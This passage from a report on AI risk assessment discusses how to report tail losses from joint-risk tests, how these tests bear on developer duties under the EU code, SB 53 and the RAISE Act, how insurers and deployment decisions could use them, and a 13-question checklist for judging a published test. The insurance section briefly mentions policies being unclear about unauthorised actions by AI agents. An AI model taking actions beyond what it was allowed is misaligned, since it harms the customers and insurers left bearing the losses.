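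Under this rule, the office could report its expected loss with the range, and the $1,000 billion loss if all three factors occur. It should probably leave out its 99% expected shortfall, which only repeats the $1,000 billion it assigned to the top row. A tail figure would be easier to justify if experts had estimated a range of losses for each combination and a second team had obtained similar results.

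R-BED is a proposal by one independent researcher, and Srivastava says none of it has been tested empirically. The rule on tail figures is still sensible because it prevents a precise number from hiding a lack of evidence. Its weakness is the word "defensible", which assessors could interpret generously if they want to publish a tail figure.

The office also has to decide how much detail to publish. Readers can't check the result without the definitions, the probabilities and the model, but a detailed account of how an attack could succeed might help an attacker. Workshop participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. Some also wanted legal protection for organisations that disclose a danger in good faith before anyone has fixed it.

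### Who could use the result

Developers of the most advanced models could use a joint-risk test to help meet their legal duties. Under the EU's code of practice, the test's scenarios could contribute to systemic risk modelling, which Jackson and colleagues say falls under Measure 3.3, and its probabilities could contribute to systemic risk estimation. A developer would have to narrow the office's version of the test to the risks from its own models.

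California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments. Its $1 billion damage threshold illustrates why a developer should report more than the chance of exceeding a threshold. In the office's example, the chance of losing more than $1 billion is almost the same with dependence (23.0%) as under independence (22.4%), even though dependence triples the expected loss. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, which could in time improve the records that assessors use to check their models. These duties depend on exact wording, so a developer should take its definitions from the current legal text, not from a summary.

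Insurers have a more immediate financial interest. Business Standard (2026) reports that executives at an Indian insurance conference in October were worried about cyberattacks that spread through shared technology and cause many claims at once. Hitesh Joshi, who heads the reinsurer GIC Re, said that insurers differed in how well they could stress-test such losses. Existing policies may also be unclear about whether they cover unauthorised actions by an AI agent. A joint-risk test could help an insurer find customers who depend on the same AI supplier. But the insurer still has to decide how much capital to hold, even when poor evidence about extreme losses means the test can only give bounds on the risk. It could hold extra capital, limit how much it will pay for any one event, or exclude losses that it can't estimate.

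Developers could also use a test to decide whether to release a model. R-BED has five possible decisions: deploy the system, restrict it, refer the decision to a higher authority, fix a problem and retest, or stop. The developer must set the acceptable failure rate before testing, and a claim about that rate counts as supported only if the highest plausible rate is within the limit. If a developer set a limit of 34% for O given C and M, and its evidence suggested a range of 30% to 70%, the claim would remain unresolved. Under Srivastava's rules, a developer can't fully deploy a system while a claim linked to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. A major update to the model could invalidate the earlier evidence and require new tests.

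These uses need different standards of evidence. Jackson and colleagues say that a rough estimate, or a likely underestimate, may be good enough for ranking safeguards. A limit on acceptable risk needs a cautious upper estimate. Many current methods cover only some of the possible scenarios, so they tend to underestimate the total risk. This makes them least suited to showing that a model is below a safety limit.

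### A checklist for a published test

A reader has enough reason to reject a test's main figure if the questions about dependence or consistency go unanswered. Weak answers to the other questions are reasons to trust the figure less.

1. Are the factors, the time period and the losses defined well enough for someone to say later what happened?
2. How did the assessor choose the experts, and can readers see their individual answers?
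3. Did the experts estimate dependence, or did the assessor multiply marginal probabilities?
4. Do the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 100%, and are the conditional probabilities consistent with the marginals?
5. How much does the result change when the assessor moves the most uncertain inputs, both separately and together?
6. What range of losses do the marginal probabilities allow on their own?
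7. Does each scenario have a range of losses or only a single figure?
8. If the assessor reports a tail figure, what evidence is there about the tail?
9. Has the assessor worked backwards from an unacceptable loss and looked for routes outside the model?
10. Which parts has anyone tested against trials or incidents?
11. Has a separate team, with different experts and a different model, ranked the safeguards in the same order?
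12. Who paid for the test, and did the same organisation both build and check the model?
13. Which new events or evidence would lead the assessor to revise the result?
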